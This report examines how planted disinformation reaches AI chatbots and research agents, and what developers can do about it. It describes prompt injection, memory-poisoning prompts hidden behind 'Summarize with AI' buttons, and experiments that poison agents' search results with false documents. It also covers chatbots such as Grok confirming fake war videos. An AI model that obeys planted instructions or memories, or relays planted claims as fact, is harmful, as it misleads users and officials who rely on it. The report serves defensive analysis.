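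How much a campaign publishes is a poor measure of how many people see or believe the resulting chatbot answers. The American Sunlight Project attributes millions of articles a year to the Pravda network, but those articles increase the harm only if they change what chatbots tell people.

### Can a chatbot change someone's mind?

Chatbots can change political opinions when researchers tell them to. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), consisted of three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements on a political issue, talked to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues in all.

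The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. But the most persuasive combinations of settings were also less accurate, with 29.7% of claims inaccurate against an average of 16.0%. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

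The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the results fit a simpler explanation, that a model told to give more facts runs out of accurate ones.

Lin and colleagues found smaller effects in a study of elections published in *Nature*. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for that candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Political advertising, by a realistic estimate, shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The effects were larger among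 about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American, and reached double digits in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. People may hold weaker views on a ballot measure than on a presidential candidate. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but those supporting right-leaning candidates were less accurate.

### Persuasion experiments and ordinary answers

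Planted claims usually reach people under very different conditions from those in persuasion experiments. A user might ask who hit the monastery in Kyiv, read a few sentences and move on. The chatbot hasn't been instructed to persuade the user, and the false claim may appear beside the true account. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in Lin's experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations outside a survey.

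Being short may not make an ordinary answer much less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message with no conversation, and it moved opinion by 6.1 or 6.9 points, depending on the model. A conversation added only another 2.9 to 3.6 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive and tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, these messages were written entirely to persuade, whereas a planted claim may be one sentence in a balanced answer.

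Hackenburg's data allow a very rough guess at the effect of one such sentence. Across instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If a planted claim had the same effect and faded at the same rate, about 0.1 points would remain after a month. The 0.3 figure is a correlation among one-sided arguments, so it may well overstate how much a single claim changes someone's general opinion of, for example, military aid to Ukraine.

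It could also greatly understate the effect on a belief about one event. Someone who has never heard of the monastery and reads that Ukraine bombed it may accept this, especially if they trust the chatbot and see no sign that anyone is trying to persuade them. The experiments measured political attitudes and candidate preferences, not whether people believed a single false report, so they leave the most important value of *b* unknown.

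Even a sizeable effect would barely move national opinion in the invented case. Over 30 days, the campaign would produce 300,000 bad answers. If each reached a different voter in a country with 50 million voters, 0.6% of voters would see one. An average effect of 3 points on those people would move the national average by 0.018 points. A campaign has a better chance if it needs to mislead only a few people, such as the voters in one small district or the journalists covering a story.

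### Chatbots can also correct people

The formula counts only bad answers, although the same systems can reduce false beliefs. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which people who held a misconception about economics had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT. The researchers told it to argue as persuasively as possible for the consensus among academic economists, without deceiving people or making up evidence. As the title indicates, ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased.

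ChatGPT was instructed to persuade in this experiment too, so the experiment is no closer to ordinary use than the others. But the chatbots in NPR's test debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time without that instruction. At that rate, the 100,000 questions in the invented case would produce 75,000 corrections and 10,000 bad answers. The corrections would outweigh the harm if each did more than about 13% as much good as a bad answer did harm.

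That balance is probably too favourable. Some people who receive a correction already doubted the story, so they learn little from it. Bad answers are also concentrated on particular stories, such as the one about artists who supposedly criticised Armenia's prime minister, and corrections on other subjects don't help the people misled about that one.

The effect of AI answers also depends on what people would have read otherwise. In NPR's test, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results linked to them. But chatbots did better than search engines, and AI summaries did worse. Someone who switches from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore be less likely to be misled, while someone who reads only the summary above the search results may be more likely to be.

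### Effects that do not depend on belief

Propaganda can work without persuading anyone. *Authoritarian Propaganda* (Huang and Chen, 2026), a review of research on authoritarian governments, lists signalling, collective influence and upward messaging alongside persuasion. The Social Design Agency apparently wants to make Russia look powerful and to impress the officials who fund it. These aims resemble signalling and upward messaging, and neither requires a chatbot user to believe anything.

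A disinformation campaign may also aim to create doubt. An audit that counts only answers endorsing a false claim would miss the harm from an answer that leaves readers unsure what happened.

A campaign can also waste its opponents' time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that flooded analysts with requests to debunk material. The more requests the analysts had to deal with, the more time they lost, even if no member of the public ever saw the claims. Planted pages could similarly waste the time of staff who check chatbots' answers.

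### The cost of overstating the threat

Exaggerated warnings help campaigns that gain from looking powerful. According to *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Kremlin campaigns also inflate their own influence to confuse researchers. The article cites research showing that panic about disinformation can lower trust in the media, make people more sceptical of credible reporting and increase support for repressive policies. Attention to a rare but dramatic risk may distract from more routine misuse of AI, such as writing phishing messages.

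This is a good reason to be careful with headline figures. A news story saying that a third of chatbot answers repeat Russian propaganda could easily reach more people than the answers do. Many readers will think the figure means a third of everything chatbots say about the war, or about politics generally, and may conclude that they can't trust anything they read.

But the research is about alarm over disinformation in general, and it is unclear how much warnings about AI add to that alarm. Trust in news has fallen to 37%, the lowest since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015, though many other things could explain the fall. Not reporting the problem also does harm, because developers have fixed some bad answers only after journalists reported them.

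The economics experiment suggests that telling people Russia has "infected" chatbots might make them less willing to accept a correct answer about the monastery, because they may trust a chatbot's corrections less when they think it is biased. This is a guess, since the experiment studied perceptions of domestic political bias, not foreign manipulation.

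## What happens when AI agents act on planted information?

A false claim can do damage without persuading anyone if a machine acts on it. On 23 April 2013, hackers broke into the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. Within seconds the Dow Jones index fell by 143.5 points and the S&P 500 lost more than $136 billion in value, according to Gambini's *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (2015). Prices recovered almost as quickly.

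Nobody knows for sure what caused the crash, but many analysts blamed automated trading programs, according to R&D World. The Conversation explains that such programs have to act before everyone else in the market, so they rarely have time to check a source. A quick check was available in this case. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the message never appeared on the agency's own news wire.

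AI agents carry out tasks in several steps, using tools such as search, email or a payment account. Someone who asks a chatbot a question sees the answer, and perhaps some links, and can decide whether to believe it. With an agent, the user may see only the result, such as a purchase or a finished report, and not the false page that influenced it many steps earlier.

In a recent US military case, an AI error passed through several steps, although nobody had planted false information. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report, circulated during the war with Iran, which warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, an analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo,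 and the chatbot wrongly identified it as nuclear components. The analyst missed the error, used AI again to format the text as a normal intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command.

Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had produced its contents, and called off the boarding. The formatting probably made the error harder to spot, because the report no longer looked like a chatbot's answer. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the story to four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war".

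### False content, hidden instructions and planted memories

An outsider can mislead an agent in three ways that people often confuse:

| What the outsider plants | What goes wrong | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| False content on a page | The agent accepts a false claim as fact | As long as searches return the page |
| Hidden instructions (prompt injection) | The agent obeys the outsider as if the user had given the order | Usually one task |
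| An entry in the agent's stored memory | The agent treats the entry as something the user wanted it to remember | Until somebody deletes it |

Only false content is disinformation in the ordinary sense. An instruction is neither true nor false, and an agent can obey one hidden on an accurate page. A filter that caught every hidden instruction would still let through a false article that contained none. An entry planted in an agent's memory can contain either a false claim or an instruction.

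A campaign can combine all three. For example, a page could carry a false story along with a hidden instruction to remember its publisher as reliable. The agent might then be less critical of the publisher's next story, even if that story has no hidden instruction.

Companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that over 60 days it had found 31 companies using 50 different prompts to try to make assistants favour them in future. The companies hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages and in emails. A user who clicked got a summary, but the request also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sold security products.

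Microsoft counted attempts without establishing how many succeeded. The prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The prompts were promotional rather than political. As a hypothetical political risk, Microsoft describes an assistant that has stored one news outlet as the most reliable and might base every news summary on it, while the user assumes that the summary is balanced.

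### A briefing on a disputed election

Suppose the losing side disputes an election, and another country's foreign ministry has an AI agent that writes a briefing on the dispute every morning. At 2 a.m. one day, a website posing as a provincial newspaper falsely reports that the province's election commission has stopped counting after finding 40,000 pre-marked ballots.

At five, the agent searches for overnight news. Nobody else has written about the province, so the search returns the planted page, and the agent notes that the local press reports a halt to the count. When it condenses its notes into a briefing, it drops the attribution to the local press, so the briefing states as fact that the commission has stopped counting.

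At seven, a second agent prepares talking points for the minister. It searches the web and the ministry's files, finds the claim in each, and marks it as confirmed by two sources, one of them the ministry. The minister expresses concern in public, and newspapers report the remarks. The next morning, the first agent finds those reports and counts them as further evidence.

With the figures from the earlier calculation, an agent that treated the planted page, the briefing and the newspaper stories as three independent reports would raise its estimate of the claim's probability from 10% to 75%, although none of the three adds any evidence.

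Neither a scan of the page for hidden instructions nor a review of the agent's memory would have found anything. If the second agent had traced the claim to its origin, it would have discovered that its two sources were the same. That would have prevented the false confirmation, but the original error would have remained in the briefing.

To catch that error, the first agent or an official needed to check with the provincial commission, much as a trader in 2013 could have checked the Associated Press's wire. If the commission had announced no halt, the story should have been left out of the briefing or included as an unverified claim from an unknown website. This check is weaker if the commission is itself accused of fraud, and the ministry would then also need accounts from election observers or its own embassy.

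### How easily do research agents accept a false page?

The example assumes that the agent accepts the planted story, which recent experiments suggest is realistic once a search has returned the page. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that plan searches, gather evidence and write long reports. They gave the agents 100 research tasks and added false documents, which contained no hidden instructions, to the search results. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion.

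No report failed without the false documents, but with one, an average of 54.7% failed across two open-source agent designs that each ran on three language models. More documents made little difference, and the failure rate peaked at 61.0% with three. Publishing many pages may help a campaign appear in search results, but in this test a single retrieved page was almost as effective as several.

Timing mattered much more. The failure rate was 40.5% when the agent saw the false document before starting its research and 85.5% when it saw the document just before writing. An agent that sees a false claim early has more chances to find something that contradicts it. The ministry's second agent is more vulnerable because it receives the claim late and in a finished briefing. The failure rate was also higher for documents that looked like academic papers (61.0%) than for ones that looked like social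 media posts (37.5%). This suggests that a fake think tank would be more effective against such agents than a fake X account.

The models running the agents could identify a false document when asked to check it, but they often failed to do so while working on another task. Zhu and colleagues used only documents that five AI models with web search had each classed as false, and those five included all three models that ran the agents. When the researchers told one of the agent designs to verify its evidence and added a second check of the final report, the failure rate was still between 15% and 62%, depending on the model. The second check searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the false document again and accept it.

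Google's Gemini Deep Research endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one false document and in 54% when given three. The researchers could not alter its web search, so they presented the documents as the user's own files, which an agent might reasonably trust more than a web page.

*DRNOISE* (2026) tested whether agents check a convenient claim against records. One task asked which supplier had held a valid safety certificate on a given date and delivered all its March shipments on time. The agent had to work out the answer by combining certificates, schedules and delivery records. The researchers then added a short trade article naming the wrong supplier and left all the records in place. Across 100 such tasks, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and the four models that had done well without the false documents lost between 66 and 88 percentage points. The agents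 often found truthful records but still accepted the false claim.

A simple model in *DRNOISE* shows how a capable agent can fail in this way. Suppose that an agent has seen a false claim and needs *m* more steps to find the proof against it, and that at each step it stops searching with probability *s*. Even if it always accepts the proof once it has found it, it will give the false answer with probability

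1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ.

If the ministry's agent needs three steps to reach the commission's records and has a one-in-five chance of stopping at each, it will accept the planted story about 49% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how small chances of stopping early add up. The benchmark is harder than many real disputes because none of its truthful documents states the right answer outright, as a published fact-check would.

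In both experiments, the researchers put the false page directly into the material the agent could search. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied how an outsider might get it there. They found that agents often rely on the same few publicly editable pages, such as Reddit threads, for many different questions on a topic. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

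In a simulation that didn't change the real web, the researchers added a short recommendation for an invented name to one such page. When the agents received the altered text, 38% to 51% of their reports mentioned the name. But many of the questions were about things like restaurants and antivirus software, where an extra recommendation doesn't contradict other sources. More sources would usually contradict a false claim about an election.

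### Chatbots in government

Officials already use chatbots for work like the ministry's briefing. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* examines this use in Germany, Switzerland and the UK. Redbox, a British government tool for research and summaries, had over 6,000 users in summer 2025. By October, the government was winding it down as commercial products replaced it. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts.

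When AlgorithmWatch asked for the prompts a minister had written in office, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that role. The British government released seven questions that its technology secretary had put to ChatGPT, but rejected later, broader requests as "vexatious". Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing what officials ask chatbots, let alone whether planted material has affected the answers.

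AlgorithmWatch also warns of false consensus. If several officials ask chatbots similar questions, their advice may match only because the chatbots gave them similar answers. A planted report could reach several briefings this way, and the officials would seem to a minister to have reached the same view independently.

A chatbot's reading of the evidence can also change for reasons unrelated to a campaign. In one of AlgorithmWatch's small tests, the chatbot reversed its answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported when the request named a politician from a different party as the intended reader. Other tests showed no such effect. An official who noticed a slanted briefing would therefore have trouble telling whether the slant came from a planted source or from the wording of the request.

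### Chatbots as public fact-checkers

On X, users can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. Grok replies in public, so one wrong answer can mislead everyone who reads the thread. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted almost 1.7 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and its rival Perplexity on X between February and September 2025.

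DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts from June 2025. An AI-generated video of a destroyed airport in Tel Aviv had over 6.8 million views, and Grok answered 312 requests to check it. It both confirmed and denied that strikes had damaged the airport, sometimes within the same minute. At first, 31% of its answers accepted the video as real. The answers improved after X displayed a community note (a correction written by contributors) and Grok began to cite it.

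A campaign can exploit inconsistent answers. If each answer independently has a 31% chance of endorsing a fake, asking five times gives an 84% chance of at least one endorsement (1 − 0.69⁵), which the campaign can share as a screenshot. The person who posted the airport video invited people to check it with Grok, although Grok's answer contradicted him when he tried it himself.

Accurate news can also mislead a chatbot. Grok cited reliable reports about the fighting, then accepted another fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, as real. The reports were good evidence that Iran had attacked, but not that the video was genuine.

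*@Grok Is This True?* found that, on a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so the chatbots did worse than people, but by less than the raw figures suggest. Versions of Grok accessed through its API did better than the public bot.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, the chatbots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. This result provides some of the evidence missing from the persuasion experiments, because it concerns belief in particular claims. It also suggests that a wrong verdict could do real harm, though the experiment did not measure the effect of wrong fact-checks separately.

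Breaking news remains difficult for chatbots. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that Grok confidently spread misinformation about the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney and about US strikes on Iran. When Full Fact tested several chatbots in 2026, one treated a fake council poster as official.

Grok may also be weakening the community notes that improved its answers about the airport. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper that found fewer contributors and notes in the three months after Grok's launch than earlier trends predicted. AI programs have also begun to write notes, and their share of the notes rated helpful rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January. If Grok cites a note that another AI system wrote from the same false page, it repeats the mistake of the ministry's second agent.

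### Campaigns against agents

Far fewer campaigns have been documented against agents than against chatbots, and the clearest attempts are commercial. Some came from the companies that Microsoft found. In another case, an online forum about medical supplements recognised, after publicity about the research by Zhang and colleagues, that people were targeting it with posts meant to manipulate AI answers, and it changed its moderation. Nobody seems to have shown that a page planted by a state caused an agent to make a purchase, place a trade or write a false official report.

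One reason may be that states mostly want to influence public opinion, and a report an agent writes for one office has few readers. But a company can profit from a single recommendation.

Attacks on agents are also harder for outsiders to see. Researchers can ask a public chatbot thousands of questions, but they cannot read a ministry's internal briefings. The public learned about the error involving the Chinese ship only because people who knew of it talked to reporters. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened in the military before.

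## What can developers and deployers do about it?

In the invented foreign ministry case, an official could have kept the false report out of the briefing by calling the election commission. Developers and deployers can't check every claim their systems handle this way, but they can try to stop false ones at several earlier points, starting with the training data.

### Removing campaign pages before training

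A developer that knows which sites a campaign runs can remove those sites' pages from its training data. DFRLab recommends auditing public archives such as Common Crawl and filtering out harmful material before new models are trained on it. It says smaller developers need this most, because they depend more on such archives and are less likely to have strict quality controls. Meta told NPR that its protections include "filtering the data the model learns from". Nobody seems to have measured how much such filtering improves a model's answers about a covert campaign's claims.

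Blocking a list of known campaign sites removes few honest pages, but it misses copies on other sites. Catching those copies requires software that classifies pages by their text, and when campaign pages are rare, even a small error rate can block many more honest pages than campaign pages. For example, if one page in a thousand belongs to a campaign, a million pages include 1,000 campaign pages and 999,000 honest ones. A filter that catches 95% of campaign pages and wrongly blocks 1% of honest ones would block 950 campaign pages and 9,990 honest ones, or about ten honest pages for every campaign page.

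If *p* is the campaign's share of all pages, *t* the share of campaign pages that the filter catches and *f* the share of honest pages that it blocks, the number of honest pages lost for each campaign page caught is

*f*(1 − *p*) / (*t* × *p*).

On an obscure subject where one page in ten comes from the campaign, the same filter removes only about one honest page for every ten campaign pages. So it makes sense to use such a filter mainly on subjects and languages that campaigns target.

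A filter probably wouldn't remove honest pages at random. An article that quotes a Russian claim to refute it looks a lot like one that spreads the claim, so the filter may remove corrections too. That could do more harm than losing a random 1% of honest pages, which a developer with billions of pages could tolerate.

Removing near-identical text from training data reduces memorisation, according to *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026). A standard way to find such text is to compare the sets of short word sequences, *A* and *B*, in two pages:

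similarity = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Developers can measure how similar two pages are by dividing the number of word sequences they share by the number that appear in either. A technique called MinHash estimates this ratio from a small fingerprint of each page, which makes it practical for very large collections. But a translation shares almost no word sequences with the original, so a network that publishes in dozens of languages can largely escape detection by this method.

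Developers could also keep doubtful pages and label them. Models normally learn from text with no record of where it came from, as *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by style. The method in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each page's web address in front of its text, then leaves the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the model also works without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinary one using 33% less data. This result concerns efficiency rather than disinformation, but a model that had learned RT's claims together with RT's address might be more likely to attribute them to RT.

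### Adding fact-checks

Fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data, according to research by Morgan Wack and others reported by NPR. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, which appears to be the same study, found that models rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked and 76% of the others. Overall they rejected 81%, which implies that fact-checkers had covered only about three in ten of the stories. Models repeated the disinformation in 3% of cases, but another 16% of responses would have left users unable to tell whether the story was true.

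The gap between 93% and 76% may exaggerate the effect of fact-checks because fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which newspapers are also more likely to have covered. The evidence that fact-checks work through training is exploratory. Models echoed the particular vocabulary of published corrections when these had appeared in time for training. A better test would choose at random which of a campaign's stories to debunk first.

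One fact-check can answer every copy of a false story, so fact-checkers don't have to match the volume of mass-produced propaganda. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate that more than 400 organisations produce about 110,000 fact-checks a year, while the Pravda network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. But NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) counts only 207 false claims across the network, which is manageable even if each needs debunking in several languages. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Steven Brill, said the network had published an average of about 18,000 articles per claim. That is roughly its whole annual output divided by 207, so the figure may include many articles that repeat none of the claims.

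Fact-checkers already publish much of their work in machine-readable form. ClaimReview is a set of tags that records the claim, the verdict and the organisation that reached it. Before 2025, it was the main fact-checking layer for Google Search, Bing and Facebook. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) draws on 236,954 ClaimReview records in 51 languages. A developer that trained on these records would also need plenty of true claims, because fact-checkers rated more than three-quarters of the claims false or misleading. Otherwise, the model might learn to reject almost anything that looks like a disputed claim.

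Corrections may also come too late to undo all the effects of false training content. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false content about capital cities and then had them play a game in which their answers determined which card they chose. Further training on the truth restored the correct fact but did not correct the decisions the models had based on the false one. A developer that tested the correction only by repeating the original question would wrongly conclude that it had repaired the model.

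### Publishers that shut out AI crawlers

Developers are trying to add reliable text, but many reliable publishers are withdrawing theirs. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined the robots.txt files of thousands of news and misinformation websites. By May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites with such a file told at least one AI crawler to stay away from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had risen from 23% in September 2023.

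About 53% of reputable sites banned GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 5% of misinformation sites. If a subject had 1,000 reputable pages and 100 misleading ones, and the bans covered the same proportions of pages, the crawler could collect about 470 reputable pages and 95 misleading ones. Misleading pages would then make up 17% of the pages it could collect, compared with 9% of all pages on the subject, even if no one published a new falsehood.

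The real effect could be smaller. The researchers measured the sites' stated rules, not what crawlers collected or what models learned. Developers can also license articles from publishers who block their crawlers. Some misinformation sites may allow crawlers only through neglect. But allowing them suits propagandists, who lose nothing when a machine copies their articles, whereas a newspaper may lose paying readers.

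Publishers could limit the damage by disallowing training crawlers but allowing those that fetch pages to answer a user's question. Many disallow both. About 45% of reputable sites disallowed ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to fetch pages during conversations.

### Blocking and rating sources

Blocking a site from search takes effect immediately, but The Decoder reports that new Pravda sites quickly replace blocked ones. The benefit may also be small, because in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* most of the answers that supported a false claim contained no Pravda link.

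Blocking state media can also remove the best source for an answer. If a user asks how Russia explained the damage to the Kyiv monastery, the best source is the Defence Ministry's own statement. One solution is to accept a state outlet as evidence of what its government claims, but not that the claim is true. The assistant could then cite the ministry for the Patriot story while relying on the wreckage and eyewitnesses to determine what hit the building.

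Ratings are more flexible than a block. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a reliability weight for its type of source:

score = similarity × reliability.

A search system can multiply each page's similarity to the query by a weight for its type of source. A planted page with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5 then scores 0.45 and ranks below a health agency's page with a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 1. In a test on 120 health documents, this weighting raised the share of relevant documents among the top five from 48% to 72%. But each document in the test was labelled with its source type, which a site posing as a newspaper would try to disguise. The planted page would also still come first in a data void, where no health agency page exists to outrank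 it.

A deployer could instead tell the model how reliable each source is and let it decide what to believe, but models respond to such labels very differently. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source and varied its stated reliability. When the stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, Gemma, an open model from Google, went from deferring to the wrong answer 1.3% of the time to 58.6%. GPT-5.4's rate changed little. If a deployer overrates even one source, a model like Gemma could accept many of that source's false claims.

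NewsGuard sells ratings of 35,000 publishers and a continuously updated list of false claims with rebuttals. When it gave a model access to both and tested it with 30 prompts about Russian falsehoods, the model repeated none of the falsehoods, while the top ten chatbots repeated them 20% of the time. The test was close to an open-book exam, because the system gave the model NewsGuard's own rebuttal whenever a prompt matched a listed claim. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. NewsGuard also doesn't report in its announcement how many reliable pages the system wrongly excluded.

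NewsGuard also publishes many of the audits that create demand for these products. This conflict of interest doesn't make its results wrong, but buyers should want an independent test on stories not yet on its list. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) offer a free alternative, *CRED-1*, which combines openly licensed lists of unreliable sites with other signals. They advise using it as only one signal among many. Free ratings remove the commercial conflict, but not the political objections to rating publishers at all.

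Chatbots check facts much better when researchers give them summaries of PolitiFact's articles, but this finding needs similar caution. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored 0.90 out of 1 with the summaries, while standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 without them. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the score measured agreement with PolitiFact. The experiment therefore shows that models can find and use a relevant fact-check in a small set of articles, but not that they can judge a claim nobody has checked.

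### Counting origins and flagging data voids

A reputable site can reprint a false story, so source ratings don't solve the problem of copied sources. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites an experiment in which exact repetition from one source swayed models as strongly as real agreement among several. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* uses MinHash to group near-identical reports so that a system can count them as one, regardless of the outlets' reputations.

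To connect the Korean and English versions of the story about Armenian tomatoes, a system has to trace where each report got its information, because text matching won't link them. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a model to do this. The model traces each source to its "evidence root", looking for signs of copying such as identical figures or quotations, and passes the answer only if its sources have at least two different roots. A newspaper article that adds independent checking to a press release counts as a second root, but a paraphrase of the release doesn't.

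Tracing a claim back to at least two original sources before accepting it takes extra computing time, and a campaign can invent two sources. The rule would also reject many true stories in their first hours, when only one reporter has reached the scene. An assistant could still report such a story if it named the reporter and said that nobody else had confirmed it.

Search engines can also warn users that a subject has little reliable coverage. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* notes that some already do, though inconsistently, and proposes passing these warnings on to chatbots. It also suggests that search companies work with news organisations to fill data voids in advance. A warning is easier to produce than an article, but it doesn't give the user any information about what happened.

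### Google's spam rules

On 15 May 2026, Google extended the opening definition of its spam policies to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) describes this as a clarification that added no new rules. Sites that break the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results.

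Google already prohibits much of what the Pravda network appears to do. Its policies forbid generating many pages by scraping other sites' content, including through automated translation, where this adds little value for users. The policies cover how pages are produced and promoted, so Google can enforce them without deciding whether a political claim is true. But a single original article containing a careful lie is much harder to classify as spam. A separate rule against exploiting another site's reputation exempts press release services and sites designed for users' posts, and campaigns can use both.

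The early results are mixed. Thomas Germain, who invented the hot dog contest, reports in *The AI at Google is being manipulated* (2026) that the search consultant Lily Ray fooled Google's AI within days of the change with a claim about a colleague's talent for building sandcastles. Ray has noticed that Google and ChatGPT sometimes seem to leave out companies that rank themselves first, although neither Google nor OpenAI confirmed this. Another consultant, Harpreet Chatha, expects marketers to pay YouTube creators instead of writing blog posts. The rules cover only Google Search, so a page that Google removes may still reach assistants that use another index.

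### Writing a better answer

If a false page reaches the model, the model can still challenge it. In NPR's test, Gemini rejected the premise that Ukraine had bombed the monastery and attributed the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign. The attribution tells the user why the story exists, which rejecting the claim alone would not do.

OpenAI referred NPR to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and includes the instruction to "focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources". Anthropic said it designs Claude to "note when claims are disputed or when sources may conflict". Both aims are sensible, but they can conflict. Somebody disputes almost every claim about a war, and an assistant that reports every dispute without weighing the evidence helps a campaign meant to spread doubt.

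Models also make errors when they are too suspicious. Full Fact found that Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact had published an article about the footage. Developers should therefore test models on surprising true claims as well as false ones, because a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score on an audit made up only of falsehoods.

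When the evidence is uncertain, an assistant should say so at the start of its answer. Wack told NPR that a caveat is of doubtful value if readers must first scroll past several paragraphs of disinformation. Even a correct verdict may not help readers. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a model correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The later experiment with Grok and Perplexity had a better result, so the effect may depend on the model or on how it explains its verdict.

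The assistant can also decline to answer. This prevents a false answer but leaves the user with nothing, and NewsGuard's audits show how much a high refusal rate can make a chatbot look better than it is. Declining does less harm when the user has another useful source. When Microsoft stopped showing AI summaries for the searches that NPR reported, users could still read the ordinary results. A chatbot could similarly decline to give a verdict and link to the official record or a fact-check.

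### Finding and fixing errors after release

In the first five months of testing AI models before and after its fact-checks appeared, Full Fact found 39 major errors. All the models that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair window gave correct answers after the fact-check appeared, but two Gemini models still called a fake image of Earth genuine. Grok corrected a false quotation it had attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor. Developers therefore need to recheck the whole answer after a fix, not just the sentence that was wrong.

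Google objected that Full Fact had tested out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI also pointed out that the test did not reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience. Companies could settle such disputes by giving auditors a way to test the consumer products at scale. Audits should cover several languages, because an assistant that rejects a story in English may still accept it in Armenian.

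Correction channels, such as DuckDuckGo's system for flagging bad answers, let users report errors that auditors didn't think to test for. A campaign can also use these channels to report true answers as false, so staff have to check the reports. A fix may cover only the exact question the user asked. Asking the question in other words and other languages would show whether the company had corrected the underlying problem.

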